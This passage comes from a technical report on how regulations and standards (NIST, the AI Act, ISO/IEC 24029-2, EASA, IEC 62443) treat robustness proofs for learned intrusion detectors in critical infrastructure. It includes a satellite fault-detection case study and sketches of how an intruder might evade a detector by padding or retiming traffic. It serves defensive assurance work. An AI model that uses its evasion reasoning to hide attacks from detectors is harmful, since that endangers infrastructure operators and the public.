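The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discusses robustness proofs directly in its 2025 report *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences. The report identifies three classes of defence against evasion that have held up comparatively well: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. All three involve trade-offs between robustness and accuracy, and formal verification also requires a lot of computation, is hard to scale and supports only some operations. The experiments on Kitsune, CADE and ACID showed the same limits in intrusion detectors.

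The report is a reference for terminology and methods, not a rule. It doesn't set a radius that a system should reach or advise infrastructure operators to demand certificates. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which CISA and its partners recommend, is also voluntary. Organisations that follow it are expected to evaluate and document the security and resilience of their AI systems, but they can choose the method.

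In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and defending against attackers who use AI. A learned intrusion detector falls under the first two, because it is a defensive tool that itself needs protection. The profile guides how organisations manage security by listing outcomes to work towards, and it does not set a test for products.

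### Proof, test or process

| Text | Who has to follow it | Main date | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 and related provisions | Suppliers of high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 for infrastructure | Tests chosen by the supplier, and processes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of intrusion detectors | 11 December 2027 | Security tests and outside assessment, but no stated evasion test |
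| German attack-detection duty | Operators of critical infrastructure | In force since May 2023 | A process |
| CIP-015 | Operators of larger grid systems | October 2028 to October 2031 | A process |
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Nobody, as it is voluntary | December 2025 | Tests and processes |
| NIST report on adversarial machine learning | Nobody, as it is voluntary | March 2025 | Nothing, but it describes proofs |
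| NIST risk framework and draft AI profile | Nobody, as they are voluntary | 2023 and December 2025 | Evaluation and processes |

An operator that wants a certificate therefore has to require it in the supplier's contract. CISA and its partners encourage operators to negotiate terms under which suppliers disclose how their AI features work. A contract could also specify the permitted traffic changes, the certified detection rate and the false-alarm limit. A large operator could probably insist on these terms, but a small water company may have to accept whatever tests the supplier already offers. This is a reason for several operators to agree on a common specification.

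A regulator could start by requiring a test that is simpler than a proof. CIP-015, for example, could require operators to replay recorded attacks once a year, with realistic changes in timing, padding and packet counts, and to report how many the detector still caught. Such a test would reveal detectors that fail against simple attacks, though it would not guarantee detection of untried ones. It would also work with signature-based products, for which a certified radius makes little sense.

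### Current proposals

Industry proposals in the United States concentrate on wider use of AI for defence. On 17 November 2026 the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry body whose members include companies that sell security products for industrial plants, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The report is based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure sectors, government and the security industry. It argues that US policy on AI security should make keeping essential services running a central aim, because attackers now use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond.

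Its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration cover three areas: basic cybersecurity, AI-enabled defences in OT, and resilience during disruption. The second is the most relevant to learned intrusion detectors and would also benefit companies that sell them. Faster attacks are a good reason to automate detection, but they also give intruders more chances to try variations until one goes undetected. Public money for AI-enabled defences would be easier to justify if suppliers had to publish the results of evasion tests run by an independent team, along with robustness certificates where the detector's design allows them.

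## Where safety standards and safety regulators ask for formal proof

An international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, describes how to prove a neural network's robustness, and Europe's aviation regulator has studied the same methods. Neither requires such a proof. Most safety work concerns sensor noise, bad weather and worn parts, so an operator can't apply it directly to an intruder's attacks.

### A standard method without a pass mark

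Part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a specification.

In this method, engineers express the network and the requirement mathematically, then run a solver or a bound calculation. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

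Verifying the toy detector from the discussion of exact verification gave both a proof and an inconclusive answer for changes of up to 50 packets and 10 seconds. If the limits rise to 70 packets and 14 seconds, the intruder can cut the session from 120 packets and 40 seconds to 50 packets and 26 seconds. The altered session scores 0.23, below the alarm threshold of 0.25, so it is a counterexample.

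The standard covers four properties.

| Property | Question it answers | Example at the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the output stay the same while the inputs vary over a domain? | Does the alarm hold for every session of 70 to 170 packets lasting 30 to 50 seconds? |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary when the inputs change? | How far can the score move if only the duration changes? |
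| Relevance | Which inputs affect the output most? | Does the score depend more on packets or on duration? |
| Reachability | Can an AI agent reach a given set of states? | Can a system that controls the pumps ever switch them all off? |

A robustness certificate proves stability. An assessor can ask whether the output stays within a limit over a fixed domain, which corresponds to a certificate for a chosen perturbation budget. The assessor can also ask for the largest stable domain, which corresponds to the true robustness radius.

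The main requirement is that a stability criterion "shall define at least the domain value space and output value space" and the expected stability property. In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to comply, but following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

The stability clause sets no minimum for the size of the domain or the share of inputs that must pass. A supplier could satisfy the clause by defining a domain that allows one extra packet and proving that the alarm holds within it. The buyer still has to decide how much change the proof should cover.

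The rules for comparing models would be more useful in procurement. ISO/IEC 24029-2 allows networks to be compared by stability only if they perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective. Two detectors with the same ε do not meet these conditions if their software scales packet counts differently.

The standard also distinguishes local properties from global ones like those described earlier. Local properties are more common because they are easier to specify. Global properties are practical where each input has a clear meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance. Flow records meet this condition better than images do, because an engineer knows what a packet count or duration means and which values are possible.

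The standard has two important limitations for intrusion detection. It applies only to neural networks, which excludes detectors built from decision trees, and it says little about attackers. It states that conditions can "naturally or adversarially change", but its examples are a patient who moves between medical scans and a self-driving car in changing weather. Attackers were more prominent in the original proposal, where BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* mentions adversarial weaknesses as an example of the special problems of neural networks.

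### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a switch that closes an inlet before a tank overflows. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469, covers three uses of AI in this field:

1. AI inside a safety function.
2. A conventional safety function that protects equipment controlled by AI.
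3. AI that helps engineers design or develop a safety function.

A detector that stops the pumps to prevent damage would belong to the first group. A float switch that closes the inlet regardless of what a learned controller does would belong to the second. That arrangement needs much less evidence about the controller, because the switch still works when the controller is wrong. A detector that only alerts security staff doesn't clearly fit any of the three groups.

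TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a series with the same title, TS 22440, that will include requirements. They registered its first part, "Requirements", as a new project in May 2024, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

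The planned series includes "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, according to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body. That wording suggests background advice rather than a test of resistance to evasion. Any part that sets requirements could still matter to a water company, because contracts can refer to technical specifications.

### Aviation and nuclear power

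The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done the most detailed work on formal methods of any regulator discussed here. In March 2024, it published the second issue of its AI concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person and may act under human oversight. The paper develops "learning assurance", a process for showing that a trained model performs its intended function, and treats robustness as one of the main challenges.

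The paper is not binding, because it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". EASA may still refer to it in an individual certification project, and an applicant could then have to respond to its objectives before any general rule exists.

EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace completed a closer study of formal methods in April 2023. Their report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, says these methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They tried the methods on a neural network that estimates how much longer the mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error would have less immediate consequences than one in a flight-control system.

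The study combined formal methods with statistical techniques and concluded that the tools needed further development to handle larger models. It "does not recommend specific methods or tools".

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, partly in response to the AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA has also consulted on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation.

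In a paper prepared for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) lists "robustness testing" among the evidence for AI assurance and suggests that authorities ask how an applicant has verified a model's robustness. The paper does not mention formal proof. An applicant could answer with a proof, but well-designed tests might also be enough.

The same paper proposes that an AI-based tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, whereas a tool that people rely on without such a check should need approval. Verifiers such as Marabou aren't AI-based, but the same reasoning supports using a separate proof checker, as described earlier.

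In 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also published non-binding principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The document covers human factors, system architecture and managing AI over its lifetime. Much of the advice concerns the system around the model, which suits a plant where a conventional protection system can shut down the process whatever the model does.

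### Ten neurons on a satellite

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of formal proof in a safety application. It studies software that detects faults in reaction wheels, the motor-driven disks that turn a satellite. An undetected fault could end the mission, and false alarms would burden staff on the ground.

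The software first analyses a series of wheel speed and friction measurements. It summarises changes in friction as two histograms, which two neural networks use to recognise two types of fault, C and D, each with three levels of urgency. Each network has one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons.

The team wanted to prove that noise in the measurements would not change the classification. Marabou could analyze the networks but not the Python program that produced the histograms, so the researchers connected the two by sampling:

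1. Add the chosen disturbance to a measurement series ten times.
2. Compute a histogram from each altered series.
3. Record the lowest and highest value in each histogram bin, which gives a box of possible inputs.
4. Ask Marabou whether any histogram in the box receives a different class.

Each series needed three queries, one for each alternative class. Each query had 13 constraints over 60 variables, well within Marabou's capacity, and always returned a conclusive answer. One series had the least urgent form of fault C and Gaussian noise at 0.5 per cent of the signal's amplitude. For that series, Marabou found that the network assigned a histogram in the box to the next urgency level.

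The researchers tested random noise, gradual sensor drift, missing data and rescaling of the signal. Even removing half the measurements hardly changed the results for most classes, but rescaling the signal by more than 2 per cent often changed the urgency level. The results improved when the networks only had to recognise that a fault was present, as they do when certifying an alarm instead of an exact class of attack.

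The proof covers every histogram in the box, but not every disturbance of the measurements. Longuet and colleagues point out that the box may omit histograms the disturbance could produce and include others it couldn't. Using 100 altered copies instead of ten widened the box by only about 2 per cent and took about nine times as much computation, so they considered ten sufficient.

That shortcut would be risky for network traffic, where the flow exporter takes the place of the Python program. Ten packet counts sampled evenly at random from the permitted range span only 82 per cent of it on average, and an intruder can choose a value at the edge. It would be better to calculate the limits. If the workstation's session may have 120 to 170 packets and last 40 to 100 seconds, its packet rate must lie between 1.2 and 4.25 per second. A box with these limits contains every permitted combination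 of packets, duration and rate.

The networks are also far smaller than most detectors. Ten ReLU neurons have at most 1,024 combinations of active and inactive states, so a computer could check every one. The intrusion detector that Raj and colleagues recommended has about 340,000 weights, and Flood and colleagues needed more than five hours to verify one specification on a network with 2.8 million. The satellite case is good evidence that engineers can add proofs to an existing system whose small networks perform a narrow task, but it doesn't show that the same approach would work on a large traffic detector.

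The team also looked for global guarantees, limits on a histogram that ensure a particular class. It found them for the most and least urgent forms of fault C and for the absence of that fault. The limits covered all recorded histograms of the most urgent form but excluded 11 per cent of those for the least urgent. It found none for the middle level of fault C or for any form of fault D. So even at this size, a complete specification was harder to obtain than proofs about individual boxes.

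### Random faults and intruders

Many of these difficulties were already familiar in 2021, when *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) set out the views of a working group from the aviation, railway and car industries. The group named seven challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specification, data quality, explainability, robustness and verification. Specification is just as hard for intrusion detectors, as the attempts to list the features an attacker can control showed.

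The working group limited its analysis to models trained on labelled examples before deployment, which excludes autoencoders such as Kitsune and any detector that keeps learning from live traffic. The group also mostly set aside rounding errors and stated that "Cybersecurity is not addressed". These limits made the subject more manageable, but excluding cybersecurity left out the main threat to an intrusion detector.

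IEC 61508, the basic functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. At the third of its four safety levels, for example, a safety function that acts only occasionally must fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The standard controls design errors through rules for development and testing instead.

A weakness to evasion is a kind of design error, since every copy of the detector has it. But an intruder can look for the weakness and choose when to use it, so how often it shows up in random testing is a poor guide to the risk. Suppose one in 10,000 permitted alterations hides an attack. If alterations happened at random, the detector would miss one altered attack in 10,000. But an intruder who tested 30,000 random alterations on a copy of the detector would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works, which he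 could then use every time.

Redundancy may also protect less against attacks than against faults. If two sensors each fail independently on one demand in 1,000, both fail on one in a million. But two learned detectors could make the same mistake on the same altered flow, as a neural network and a random forest did under attack in tests by Raj and colleagues, and an intruder can search for such flows.

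Estimates of failure rates also depend on past experience. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of similar valves, but an intruder adapts to what engineers learn. If they retrain the detector to recognise padded packets, the intruder may switch to delaying packets, and the old success rate would no longer predict the new one.

A robustness certificate avoids some of these problems because it covers every input in a stated set, even the rarest, but engineers still have to choose that set. For a sensor, they may be able to base a reasonable range of errors on physical limits and maintenance records. An intruder, however, may use inputs outside the chosen set, for example by inserting packets when the proof covers only padding.

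IEC 62443, the main international series of security standards for industrial control systems, defines four security levels according to the threat they address. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and level 4 covers attackers with sophisticated methods, extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation. From level 2 upwards, the system requirements in part 3-3 call for continuous monitoring that can detect, characterise and report security breaches promptly. They don't set a detection rate or require a robustness proof for a learned detector.

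The levels could still help a buyer choose which changes a proof must cover. At level 2, the contract might require the proof to cover an intruder who alters timing and packet sizes with a public tool. At level 4, it might also include one who has a copy of the detector, inserts packets and spends months preparing the attack. IEC 62443 doesn't translate its levels into perturbation budgets, so the buyer and the supplier would have to set the budgets themselves. Like the ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

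### Partial proofs in an assurance case

Safety engineers often write an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Nuclear operators in the United Kingdom, for example, have to justify the safety of their plants in safety cases. Engineers don't expect one proof to establish that an entire plant is safe, so a partial proof can be valuable in such an argument even if tests have to cover the rest.

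ISO/IEC 24029-2 supports this approach. It describes formal methods as a complement to other methods, and the EASA and satellite projects both used formal methods that way. An assurance case for the pumping station might include the following.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up to 50 packets and 60 seconds to a detected attack won't remove its alarm | Exact verification on labelled attacks | The live attack may differ from the test attacks |
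| Every such change stays inside the verified box | Calculated limits for totals and rates, checked by running altered packets through the exporter | The calculation may miss a dependent feature |
| The installed detector gives the same verdicts as the verified model | Both versions run on the same recorded traffic | Rounding may change a rare verdict |
| Other practical changes rarely hide an attack | Tests by a specialist team | The team may not try the intruder's method |
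| The tank won't overflow if the detector fails | A wired float switch that the intruder can't reach | The switch may fail, at a rate engineers can estimate |

A proof is useful even when it covers only part of the system, because it settles one claim and lets testers concentrate on changes outside the verified box. The table shows where a failure would matter most, which a certified radius alone does not.

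However, an assurance case against an intruder can't simply be based on an average of the evidence. Suppose a proof covers 70 of 100 recorded attacks and testers hide three of the other 30 from the detector. The detector then withstands 97 per cent of the attacks in the test, but that isn't the probability of catching a real intruder, who might choose one of the three that worked or an attack that nobody tried.

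The argument is therefore most convincing when its parts don't share a weakness. A second detector trained on the same traffic adds little if the same altered flow can evade both. A float switch is different because changing packets doesn't affect it. But it protects only against overflow, so it wouldn't prevent an intruder from stealing data or stopping the pumps. Those attacks need their own claims and evidence, such as fresh authorisation for every stop command.
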